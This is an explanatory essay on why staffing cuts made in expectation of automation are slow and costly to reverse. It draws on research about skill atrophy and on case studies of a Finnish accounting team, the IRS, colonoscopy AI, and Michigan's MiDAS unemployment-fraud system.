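# Why staffing cuts made for automation are hard to reverse

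## What counts as reversing a staffing cut

Government agencies and companies often cut staff because they expect software to do the work. Sometimes the software falls short and the organisation wants to rebuild its staff, which tends to take much longer than cutting it. A minister or manager can abolish a post in a day, but recruiting somebody to fill it, teaching them the rules and supervising them until they can work alone may take years.

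A staffing cut made for automation reduces the number of people doing a job, and the organisation justifies it, at the time or afterwards, by pointing to software. The cut can happen through layoffs, paid departures or unfilled vacancies. Many of the best-recorded cases come from public agencies. The most important staff in these cases are adjudicators, also called examiners or assessors, who decide individual claims or accusations by applying rules to evidence.

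### Three kinds of cut

The most cautious organisations run the software alongside their staff and let people go only after seeing that it copes. But a good record is little guide to how well the organisation will manage when the software stops. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulated organisations that choose how much human skill to keep alongside an automated error-checker. The organisation with the best checker caught 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked and 21.5 percent when it first failed. The organisation with the weakest checker caught 86.8 percent and then 75.0 percent, because it had kept its people in practice. These figures come from a model, and the gap narrowed as the simulated staff retrained.

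Other organisations cut staff in expectation of automation. Michigan did this in 2012, when it laid off staff at its unemployment agency ahead of new claims software, and Canada did it when it cut pay staff ahead of the Phoenix pay system. The Dutch government now plans to remove about 25,000 full-time jobs from central government, as Stan reported in *Dutch government jobs* (2026), and counts on saving €900m in 2027, rising to €3.5bn a year from 2035. The cabinet will not set out its goals and savings plans for AI until the first quarter of 2027. AI is one part of the plan, which also scraps rules and sells buildings, so some of the posts would probably go even without AI.

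Expectations about AI have recently exceeded results. In the surveys behind McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but 14 percent reported a reduction when the year was up. Now 39 percent expect one in the year ahead. Fortune (2026), covering a survey of chief financial officers in March, cited a researcher's view that the productivity gains were still more hoped for than real. The researcher was judging a fast-changing technology at one moment. But an organisation that cuts staff based on a forecast finds out about the software's faults after the people who might have caught them have left.

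Some cuts begin for other reasons, and software later makes them permanent. The cuts at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may become an example. The agency lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, after a new administration pushed staff out through resignation offers and dismissals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the loss, FedScoop reported. If it did, the agency would not need to refill the posts. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that several IRS units had cut the staff who support AI work, leaving skills gaps that could greatly affect the agency's use of the technology.

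### Formal and working reversal

"Reversal" can mean two things. A formal reversal happens when a rule, law or order again requires a person to make or check the decision. A working reversal happens when enough competent people are in post to handle the caseload at the earlier speed and quality. A judge can bring about a formal reversal by signing an order, but no order can by itself put those people in post.

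Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that switching off a faulty system does not end the problem, even though it can look that way: "The absence of the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced." Staff may have lost judgement or confidence, and the office may still follow routines designed around the software's scores. The paper is mostly conceptual, and Frimpong concedes that there is little evidence about what happens after a system is withdrawn. For instance, the public record on Amazon's abandoned hiring tool explains why the company dropped it but contains almost nothing about how recruiters worked afterwards. Public agencies leave better records because auditors and parliaments keep asking questions.

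Rules for human oversight can have the same gap. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, it does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. An organisation could therefore fill every post and still have nobody able to do the job.

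### Four measures

Four measures help show how far a reversal has gone: who has the authority to decide, how many people are in post, how many cases they process, and how good their decisions are. Authority and staff numbers are the easiest to restore and announce.

A hypothetical benefits office has 100 adjudicators, who each decide 10 of the 1,000 claims that arrive every week. One decision in twenty is wrong. The office buys software and keeps 40 adjudicators. The software turns out to reject valid claims, a court orders that a person must decide every claim, and the office hires 60 recruits. By headcount, the office is back to where it started, with 100 adjudicators.

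But a recruit decides only 4 claims a week and gets 15 percent of them wrong. Half of the 40 veterans now spend half their time supervising. So the recruits decide 240 claims a week and the veterans decide 300.

| Measure | Before the cut | After rehiring |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | A person | A person |
| Adjudicators in post | 100 | 100 |
| Claims decided per week | 1,000 | 540 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 5% | 9.4% |

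The other 460 claims each week join the backlog of cases the office has received but not yet decided. If nothing improves for six months, the backlog grows by about 12,000. Once training ends and all 100 adjudicators work at the old speed, they can only keep pace with new claims, so those 12,000 cases remain undecided. Ten additional, fully trained adjudicators would need more than two years to clear them. An office that wants its old waiting times back may therefore need more people than it had before the cut, at least for a while.

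The IRS is a real but unfinished example of reversing a staffing cut. It lost about a third of its revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, and about a third of its tax examiners, who review returns. By January 2026 it had hired roughly 2,000 people into selected positions, but its workforce was still down 28 percent after those hires, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2026).

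The IRS had approval to hire 3,500 people to handle taxpayers' accounts and letters and 1,900 to process returns, but it did not fill all these jobs in time. *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance* (Chen, 2026) reports that by 1 January the agency had brought in 66 percent of the account staff and 3 percent of the return processors. The agency shortened the training and moved about 1,200 information technology and human resources employees into taxpayer service against their will. Hundreds of these employees failed their first certification exams, but a simple count of people assigned to the work would have included them.

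During the 2026 filing season, the number of returns and letters awaiting manual handling was 17 percent higher than in 2025. The agency had prioritized processing returns over answering phones, and its representatives answered 56 percent of the calls made to them, down from 70 percent. The staff shortage mainly affected people who needed help from a person. Most taxpayers noticed little, which Chen attributes to decades of improvement in electronic filing.

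Headcount can also recover in one role and lag in another. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where submissions rose 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9 percent, so each had more papers to handle. Similarly, an agency that rehires adjudicators but not enough supervisors could leave each supervisor with more work.

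A fair measure of quality has to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments, because an adjudicator who rejects every claim will never pay a fraudulent one.

### Five proposed causes

A working reversal may take so long because of skill atrophy, long training pipelines, budget baselines, lost manual fallback or vendor dependence. An organisation can have several of these problems at once.

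Skill atrophy is the loss of a skill through lack of practice among people still in their jobs. After clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in procedures without the AI. Gan and Gan review this study, which was observational and so cannot rule out other causes. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that both workers and managers may fail to acknowledge skill atrophy.

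A training pipeline is the sequence of recruitment, instruction and supervised work that turns a recruit into a fully productive adjudicator. A reversal takes at least as long as this pipeline, whatever the budget. Gan and Gan illustrate this with an organisation that needs 1 unit of skill, loses 10 percent of what it has each period, and must wait four periods for new training to take effect. It has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units, to get through the wait, because a promise to retrain people later provides no skill in the meantime.

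The budget baseline is the level of spending that officials take as given when they set next year's budget. Once a saving is built into it, restoring the old salaries counts as new spending, and somebody has to argue for it against every other claim on the budget. The Dutch plan books savings as far ahead as 2035, so a ministry that found in 2030 that its software didn't work well enough might have to ask for an increase just to keep its current staff.

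Manual fallback means the procedures, records, tools and practised people that let work go on without the automated system. Many of the procedures may never have been written down. Experts cited in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026) say that company procedures for tasks such as bookkeeping and data processing are often poorly documented. When the people who know an unwritten procedure leave, a new hire has nothing to learn it from.

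Vendor dependence means needing an outside supplier's software, data, knowledge or staff to do, change or take back the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026), a conceptual paper, describes how this dependence can build up unnoticed when managers see plausible AI output and believe they have replaced a capability, though they have only become more reliant on another company's platform. The Dutch government's preference for using Dutch and European suppliers where it can may ease worries about foreign control, but a ministry can depend as heavily on a Dutch supplier as on an American one.

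Besides skill atrophy, an organisation can suffer loss by departure, where a skill is lost because the people who had it have left. Practice slows atrophy, but only retention, rehiring or training deals with departures. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) separated the two by following individual paramedics through records of ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005.

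In their model, λ is the share of past experience that a worker who stays retains from one period to the next, and γ is the share of a departed worker's experience that the firm retains. If newcomers learn as usefully as veterans, atrophy accounts for (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) of the forgetting and departure for (λ − γ)/(1 − γ). With invented values of 0.9 for λ and 0.7 for γ, atrophy causes a third of the loss and departure two thirds. This happens to match the ratio they found in the ambulance data, where turnover did twice as much damage as atrophy.

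Applying that ratio to a tax office would be rash, because the ambulance firms were replacing staff lost through ordinary turnover, not a mass layoff. David and Brachet also note that new technology makes old experience less valuable, so losing it would matter less. Their model also assumes that nobody who leaves comes back, whereas rehiring former staff who are willing to return is an obvious way to speed up a reversal.

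### What "hard to reverse" means

A staffing cut is "hard" to reverse if reversing it is slow or costly. Organisations do bring people back, sometimes quickly, but they may have to offer more to do so. *AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) reports that US workers whom employers replaced with AI and then asked to return are demanding higher pay and job security.

An organisation may also stay automated because the software is better value. In the formal model of *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a task does not go back to a person once an AI agent does it at lower cost, including the cost of risk. This result holds only while human costs and organisational constraints stay fixed and switching costs are negligible. New regulation or a rise in the AI's risk could return the task to a person. The five causes above are mostly reasons to doubt that the cost of switching back is negligible.

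A slow reversal doesn't prove that the cut was a mistake, either. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker missed 41.3 percent of errors during interruptions, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest. Over the long run, though, it missed fewer, 8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent. Running down the human reserve was cheaper even after the organisation had paid for all the harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how an interruption affects the people the organisation serves. In a benefits office, a missed error can leave someone without money for rent.

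### Two rival explanations

A bad outcome after a staffing cut is weak evidence that the cut caused it, because the software may have been bad regardless of staffing. A system that applies the wrong rule will produce wrong decisions even in a fully staffed office, unless the staff have the time and authority to overrule it. If the harm stops soon after the agency fixes or withdraws the software, the cut was probably a minor part of the problem. If delays and errors continue for years, the cut is a much more likely cause. A cut can also make the technology worse, as it did at the IRS. The agency's technology division lost 29 percent of its staff and did not finish critical system updates until mid-February 2026, which delayed the processing of paper returns.

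The other possibility is that demand rose for unrelated reasons. Earlier cuts to the Dutch civil service were followed by more hiring, according to an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). That could mean the cuts went too deep, or that the state had taken on new work. AI is now adding to that work. The same article describes a study that documented 84 cases in 11 countries of AI-assisted surges in complaints, court claims and other requests to government. An agency facing such a surge would need more adjudicators even if it had not cut any.

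A backlog can grow because the office lacks capacity or because demand has risen, so intake and output need to be compared. If intake held steady while the number of decisions fell, the office lacks capacity. If both rose and the backlog still grew, demand explains at least part of the growth, and the remaining question is whether the office could have kept up if the staff who left had stayed.

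## An accounting team that had to work without its software

Skill atrophy is hard to observe while the software keeps working, because nobody needs the skill. It is also often hard to distinguish from the skill lost when staff leave. The ideal place to study it would be an office that lost its software but kept its staff. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) describe such an office in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. They found it largely by accident, while interviewing accountants at a Finnish IT services company about automation in general. Three of the accountants mentioned that the company had taken away a program they relied on.

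The company, which the researchers call AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies. The researchers knew of no earlier study of what happens to workers' skills after an employer withdraws automation. They held 18 interviews between November 2016 and April 2017, two of them with the program's vendor. For their fuller account in 2023, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues extended the study to 25 interviews, the last in 2020. Neither paper reports a staffing cut, and the program had let AccComp do more work with the same people.

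### What the program had done

The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, which a company owns for years and gradually writes down in value. A Finnish company may write off one amount in its accounts and a different amount for tax. Suppose it writes €20,000 off a machine in its accounts but claims only €15,000 for tax. It can claim the other €5,000 in a later year, and somebody has to keep track of that amount. The law and the tax office's guidance give little practical help, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it. If they lose track for a few years, the accounts and the tax reports diverge, and the source of the difference is hard to find.

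An accountant typed into the program what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated both sets of figures, allocated the differences and filled in a report identical to the tax office's form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant recalled pasting these into replies without much thought. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports.

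AccComp's management withdrew the program in 2015. The program worked well, but management wanted one standard accounting system. The new system had no equivalent functions, so the accountants went back to doing the calculations in Excel. They had relied on the program for seven years according to the 2023 paper, or for over a decade according to the 2018 paper.

### What the accountants could no longer do

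Before the switch, the accountants asked for features they wanted in the new system, but they could not give a full list because they did not know everything the old program did. Managers left out something they thought was a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the allocation of depreciation differences.

Nobody then did the allocations by hand. According to the 2023 paper, the tax agency and clients asked about mismatched balance sheets some months after the switch, but one accountant remembered the team noticing only after a year. At least one client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures in the future. AccComp had to call in the vendor's consultants, who reconstructed the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

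The accountants had forgotten how to do some tasks, and they no longer knew that this one existed. The second kind of loss seems harder to measure and more harmful, since a team can't ask for training in a task it doesn't know about, or warn a manager who is about to remove the software that does it.

Even here, atrophy was only one of three reasons the team lacked expertise. One accountant had managed fixed assets by hand before the program arrived and had since forgotten much of how to do it. Another had joined at about the same time as the program and had never learned the harder parts. AccComp had also appointed one accountant to keep up with the rules and teach them to everyone else. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise.

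### How they recovered

The accountants could still open old client records in an offline copy of the program. They copied its forms into Excel and worked backwards from the numbers to the rules behind them. They also read the program's manual and the tax regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret them. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to chamber of commerce courses. It had previously only encouraged most of them to attend outside training, but now required it. The team wrote its own manuals as it worked, and AccComp paid the vendor for advice on the most difficult cases.

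By the middle of 2017, roughly two years after the team lost the program, its skills were clearly improving, in the judgement of the people involved and the researchers who interviewed them. The relearning took less than two years, because some of that time passed before anyone noticed the errors. Nobody tested the accountants at any point. Only four of the interviewees had lost skills themselves, and they were describing events from memory.

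Recovery also took up working time. One accountant who had mostly done basic bookkeeping, along with some fixed-asset work, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again in the new system. According to *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and believed the team had been caught off guard because it had grown complacent.

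Frimpong cites the 2018 study to support the claim that switching off a system does not bring back the skills it displaced. The case supports this in that the skills did not return by themselves. But they did return once the accountants and their employer worked to rebuild them, which is a more hopeful result than Frimpong's argument might suggest.

### Why nobody stopped it

AccComp's accountants were qualified and legally liable, and they had an in-house expert to teach them, so it's a bit puzzling that they let their skills decline. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with a model of feedback loops, in which a balancing loop returns things towards their starting point and a reinforcing loop pushes them further away.

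1. The work is complicated and tedious, so people look for relief.
2. One source of relief is to do the work attentively. This means following the calculations, keeping up with the law and checking the results. Skill grows and the work becomes easier, but slowly.
3. The other is to hand the work to software, which helps at once. Both of these are balancing loops, and the quick one tends to win.
4. Software that keeps getting things right makes people complacent. Asked about the risk, one accountant insisted there had been none, because the program worked.
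5. Complacent people pay less attention. At AccComp they tuned out in training sessions and sent off reports without examining them.
6. Their skills fade, and they also miss changes in the rules, so what they do remember goes out of date.
7. The work would now be harder to do by hand than it was at the start, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. This closes a reinforcing loop.

Management's decisions create a second reinforcing loop. The software saves time and the company's performance improves, so managers see no reason to insist on training. AccComp required only its designated expert to attend outside courses, and it never assessed the other accountants' skills in this area.

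In this model, better software speeds up the loss. The accountants could rely heavily on the program because it rarely failed and could handle difficult cases. Its help function, which showed how it had arrived at a figure, may also have made things worse. The accountants hardly ever opened it, but knowing it was available made them comfortable accepting figures without an explanation. An agency that buys software with good explanations would still have to make its staff read them.

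The researchers built the model after the fact to fit one company, so we should expect it to fit. They also showed it to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who found it convincing, but this is a fairly weak test. The model doesn't specify how quickly skills fade, so a manager can't use it to predict whether they will last one year or five. Automation also doesn't always deskill workers. The 2018 paper cites one study in which company-wide planning software did not deskill its users. In another study it cites, workers lost knowledge of the task while gaining knowledge of the system, so they may perform very well until they have to work without it.

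### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge made much of this argument decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider human operators unreliable will automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, and they also have to watch the system and take over when it fails. But they used to stay able to take over by doing the work the machine now does.

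Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the feel for how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A veteran who has spent years watching screens may therefore handle the controls like a beginner. The veteran will also probably take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

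Mental skills have a similar problem. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that people would gain much from classroom teaching without practice. Monitoring is also difficult, because even a motivated person cannot keep looking for rare faults on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. If the computer also weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. AccComp's accountants were in roughly this position with a tax form that always looked right.

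The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had usually run them by hand before. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, an automated system's early record probably overstates how well it will work later, because its first supervisors learned the job without the software.

Ordinary turnover is enough to remove that advantage. In a hypothetical office where a tenth of the staff leave each year and newcomers replace them, 48 percent of the original staff remain after seven years and 35 percent after ten. After a decade, about two thirds of the staff could be people who had never done the work by hand, even if every post had been kept filled.

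Bainbridge recommended that operators practise by controlling the plant themselves for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if management dismissed that idea. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. An organisation that automated to save on staff would have to spend part of the saving on keeping people ready for something that hardly ever happens, which AccComp's managers understandably did not do.

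### A measurement from colonoscopy

The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier offers a measure of how much skill people lost, which Bainbridge's argument and the AccComp interviews do not. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors in four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

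The fall in detection from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is based on 795 patients before the software arrived and 648 afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

These doctors may not have forgotten anything. The clinics switched the AI on and off by date, so the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. Three months of partial help seems a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. If the same happened in Poland, the doctors had picked up a bad habit, which may be quicker to reverse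 than forgetting. The study did not follow them through a lasting withdrawal of the software, so it cannot settle this.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have differed in ways the records did not show. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period.

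The results with the AI switched on are also odd. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had any software, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The data fit two explanations. The doctors' skills may have declined enough to cancel out the software's help, or adenomas may have been rarer or harder to find among the patients of those months, which would have lowered detection rates both with and without the software even if the doctors had lost no skill.

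There is little comparable research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the accounting study.

### How quickly skills come back

People seem to first lose the skills they use least. The accountants at AccComp mainly forgot how to carry out a calculation, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that automation makes people lose the ability to do the rarer, peripheral tasks of a job before anyone notices. In a benefits office, those tasks would include processing unusual claims, which may well be the ones the software handles worst.

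Relearning is usually quicker than learning for the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, forgetting them and memorising them again. Office work is very different from memorising syllables, but if the same holds there, atrophy may be the mildest of the five causes. AccComp's experience fits this, since its accountants recovered within about two years while still doing their jobs. The Mississippi ambulance records fit too, since turnover was the bigger cause of forgetting there.

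However, AccComp still had most of its team, old records it could read, a unit head who knew the work well, and a vendor willing to help for a fee. An agency that has dismissed most of its adjudicators may have none of these advantages.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) is much more pessimistic. Its scheme for deciding which jobs to automate treats the loss of tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot fully write down, as effectively irreversible. It treats the ability to fall back on manual work as recoverable, but at a high cost. The scheme's weights come from a consensus among staff at the bank Santander's AI lab, so this is expert opinion, and AccComp looks like a counterexample. But the paper and the AccComp case may concern different skills. Much of what AccComp's accountants needed was in regulations, manuals and old spreadsheets,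 whereas an adjudicator's sense of when a claimant's story doesn't make sense is harder to recover from written records.

The advantage of relearning also applies only to people who once had the skill. The AccComp accountant who arrived at the same time as the program had to learn the harder parts for the first time. After enough turnover, most of an office would be in the same position and would take as long to train as newcomers.

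Atrophy can also slow that training. After a staffing cut, the people who stayed are the obvious ones to teach the recruits and check their decisions. If they have spent years approving the software's output, they may have to relearn the job before they can teach it.

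## Michigan's unemployment agency after MiDAS

Unlike AccComp, which lost its software but kept its accountants, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency laid off about a third of its staff in 2012. A year later it switched on MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which could find people guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The agency stopped those automatic findings in August 2015 but kept using MiDAS until November 2026.

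### The layoffs

The agency collects taxes from employers and pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. On 31 August 2012 it laid off 177 temporary workers hired at the height of the recession, and 255 permanent employees were to follow on 1 October. That left about 800 people, according to Wyant in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*.

Some of the 432 were adjudicators. Kenneth Hreha, a claims examiner for more than two years, lost his job in August and then had to call the agency 15 times about his own claim before anybody answered. Undark reports in *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

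It is less clear that the agency made these cuts for automation. At the time, it gave financial reasons, saying that federal unemployment funds paid for the jobs, Michigan's jobless rate had fallen, and the layoffs would save about $35m a year. However, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) lists eliminating more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff, as one of the new software's three aims. The agency laid off 432 people, or 35 percent of its workforce, which closely matches that aim.

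The state's 2010 request for bids had a similar aim, to "reduce the costs of operations", according to the news site Bridge Michigan. Auditors had also told the agency that its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud, which might have cost between $158m and $278m over three years. So the state wanted software partly because it distrusted its adjudicators' judgement.

Both explanations are probably true. The temporary workers would have gone anyway once the recession eased, and the agency had also ordered software that was supposed to make it safe to cut permanent staff. Bridge Michigan reports that a later budget cut more than 500 staff. That figure probably overlaps with the 432, since cutting another 500 from 800 would have left only about 300.

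The agency's phone service was already poor before the layoffs took effect. In August 2012 it received more than a million calls and answered fewer than a tenth of them. During one month in 2014 it received about 260,000 calls in business hours and still missed roughly 90 percent. The two counts may not be comparable, but if the agency had kept its staff, it should have answered a larger share once calls fell so much.

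### Funding that follows unemployment

In the United States, state taxes on employers pay for ordinary unemployment benefits, but the federal government pays most of the cost of running the state agencies. The Department of Labor divides this administrative funding among the states mainly by expected workload, such as the number of claims each state will process. It can add more during the year if claims exceed the forecast.

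An agency therefore gains money in a recession and loses it in the recovery. This is reasonable for simple tasks that a temporary worker can learn in a week. It works badly for adjudicators, because the extra money arrives after claims have risen and the recruits still have to be trained. By the time they can work alone, unemployment and the grant may both be falling.

This is an unusual version of the budget baseline problem, because much of Michigan's funding stopped coming. To rehire, the agency had to wait for unemployment to rise, win a special grant, or persuade state legislators to pay for something the federal government usually funds. A grant based on the number of claims also does not automatically grow when an agency spends more staff time on each claim.

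*Michigan Unemployment Claims Processing* (Evermore, 2020), testimony on behalf of a workers' advocacy group, puts Michigan's federal grant at $94.8m in 2001 and $101.9m in 2020. After inflation, the grant fell by more than a quarter. Rehiring all 432 people at their 2012 cost would have taken about a third of the 2020 grant.

State policy reduced the workload too. In 2011 Michigan cut the maximum duration of benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and tightened its rules. The share of unemployed people who received benefits fell from 40 percent just before the Great Recession to 26 percent in 2019. The smaller workload probably reduced the agency's grant.

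### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS went live in October 2013, replacing a 30-year-old mainframe system that had required a person to review fraud accusations. The state has not published details of how MiDAS worked, but Undark describes the process, drawing on court documents and interviews with lawyers.

MiDAS searched up to six years of records for signs of fraud. When it flagged someone, it sent a questionnaire to that person's account on the benefits website, which people had little reason to check once their benefits had ended. The person had ten days to reply. MiDAS then sent a letter with the fraud charge, and the agency demanded repayment plus a 400 percent penalty. After a 30-day appeal period, the agency could take money from wages and tax refunds.

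One of two especially bad rules spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did over longer periods. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before he was laid off in February. The agency divided this by the quarter's 13 weeks, got $723.62 a week, and concluded that he had been working while he claimed benefits.

Under the other rule, when a worker and an employer gave different accounts, MiDAS treated the employer's account as correct. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit a cleaning job, but Colvin said she had been suspended and never called back. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. An examiner with time to make a phone call might have learned this in 2014. Instead, Colvin waited nearly six years for a judge to dismiss the charge. In the meantime, a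 sheriff's office turned her down for a job because of the charge and her unpaid debt to the state.

The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. According to Charette, the findings and fines increased the agency's funds from around $3m to more than $69m in little more than a year. This gave managers a reason to believe the system was working, and they kept defending it even though the administrative courts were reviewing or overturning 64 percent of the fraud claims.

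### What human involvement was worth

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 percent, comes from the agency's first review, in 2016, of about 22,000 findings the software had made on its own. A fuller review later covered 40,195 such cases and found that 85 percent were wrong. It also covered 22,589 cases with some human involvement and found that 44 percent were wrong.

The 93 and 85 percent error rates are compatible if the first review covered part of the larger group. The rate for the remaining cases would then have been about 75 percent.

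| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August or September 2015 | Cases | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first review | about 22,000 | 93% | about 20,500 |
| Software alone, remaining cases (calculated) | about 18,200 | about 75% | about 13,700 |
| Software alone, all cases | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The categories were not very firm. In early 2017 the agency thought it had about 22,000 software-only cases and 28,000 that involved staff. By the end, the software-only group had nearly doubled and the other had shrunk, so the agency may have reclassified some cases after closer review. Evermore's testimony applies the 93 percent rate too broadly, to at least 37,000 workers.

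The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human involvement, so it doesn't show that having a person involved halved the error rate. The computer selected the suspected cases before staff got involved and contacted claimants, as the agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Claimants who could be reached may also have differed from those who never saw the questionnaire.

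The reasons for the errors are more informative. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5 percent of them. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the reversals:

- In 72 percent, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor later disallowed.
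- In 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant during the review and learned something new.
- In 7.5 percent, it already had relevant information that had arrived after the original decision.
- In 5 percent, it had not overpaid the claimant at all.
- The other 0.5 percent were cases that the state's hearing system had sent back.

Most of these errors came from a bad rule that staff had either applied or let through. More staff would not have prevented them unless they had the authority to reject the rule. About 13 percent of the cases reviewed were reversed for reasons other than averaging, and those errors are closer to the kind that a careful adjudicator with enough time could have caught.

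A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, and many employers didn't cooperate. Some claimants may have worked while collecting benefits, but the agency could not prove it.

### Human review returns

Michigan formally reversed the automation less than two years after MiDAS launched. From August 2015, trained staff had to investigate and decide every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information. In a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit, the agency agreed not to return to automated fraud findings without human review. It also agreed to re-examine its earlier automated findings, and later reported repaying $21m. Also in 2017, legislators reduced the fines, improved the notices and gave people accused of fraud a right to free legal representation.

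Compensation took much longer. A separate lawsuit filed in 2015 led to a $20m settlement, which a court approved in January 2023. In July 2024 the agency was still asking 377 potential class members to return their paperwork, according to *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

The agency seems to have coped with human review mostly by accusing far fewer people. While MiDAS was making automatic findings, the agency issued about 63,000 fraud findings in roughly two years, or more than 2,500 a month. In 2018 it opened 4,506 investigations, fewer than 400 a month, and imposed $36,756 in fraud penalties. The 2018 figures come from *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the agency's reply to state auditors. They cover only cases about unreported pay or work, so the actual fall was smaller than they suggest.

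The penalty figures may mean that adjudicators were throwing out weak accusations, or that there were too few adjudicators to pursue real fraud. The reviews of MiDAS cover findings only through 2015, so they can't show how accurate the trained staff were afterwards.

Other parts of the agency were also showing signs of trouble before the pandemic. Over the previous five years, it had resolved an average of 74 percent of eligibility disputes within three weeks, below the federal standard of 80 percent. In 2019 its improper payment rate was 41 percent, the highest in the country. Understaffing may have slowed decisions, but MiDAS was also creating unnecessary disputes. Steve Gray, who became the agency's director in 2019 after years of representing claimants, said it flagged too many claims for staff to investigate. The delays then prompted more phone calls, which took up more staff time.

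After people regained authority over fraud findings, MiDAS still selected the cases they had to review, so they did not control their workload.

### The pandemic surge

In the week ending 4 April 2020, people in Michigan filed 388,554 new claims. Before the pandemic, the weekly record for the entire country had been 695,000. At the peak, Michigan's weekly claims were 77 times normal.

No plausible level of staffing would have been enough to handle the 77-fold increase in claims. The agency had 754 workers in March 2020, slightly fewer than after the 2012 layoffs. Keeping all 432 of the people it laid off would have given it only 57 percent more staff. Other states struggled too, and Evermore ranked Michigan eighth for the share of claimants it had paid by May 2020.

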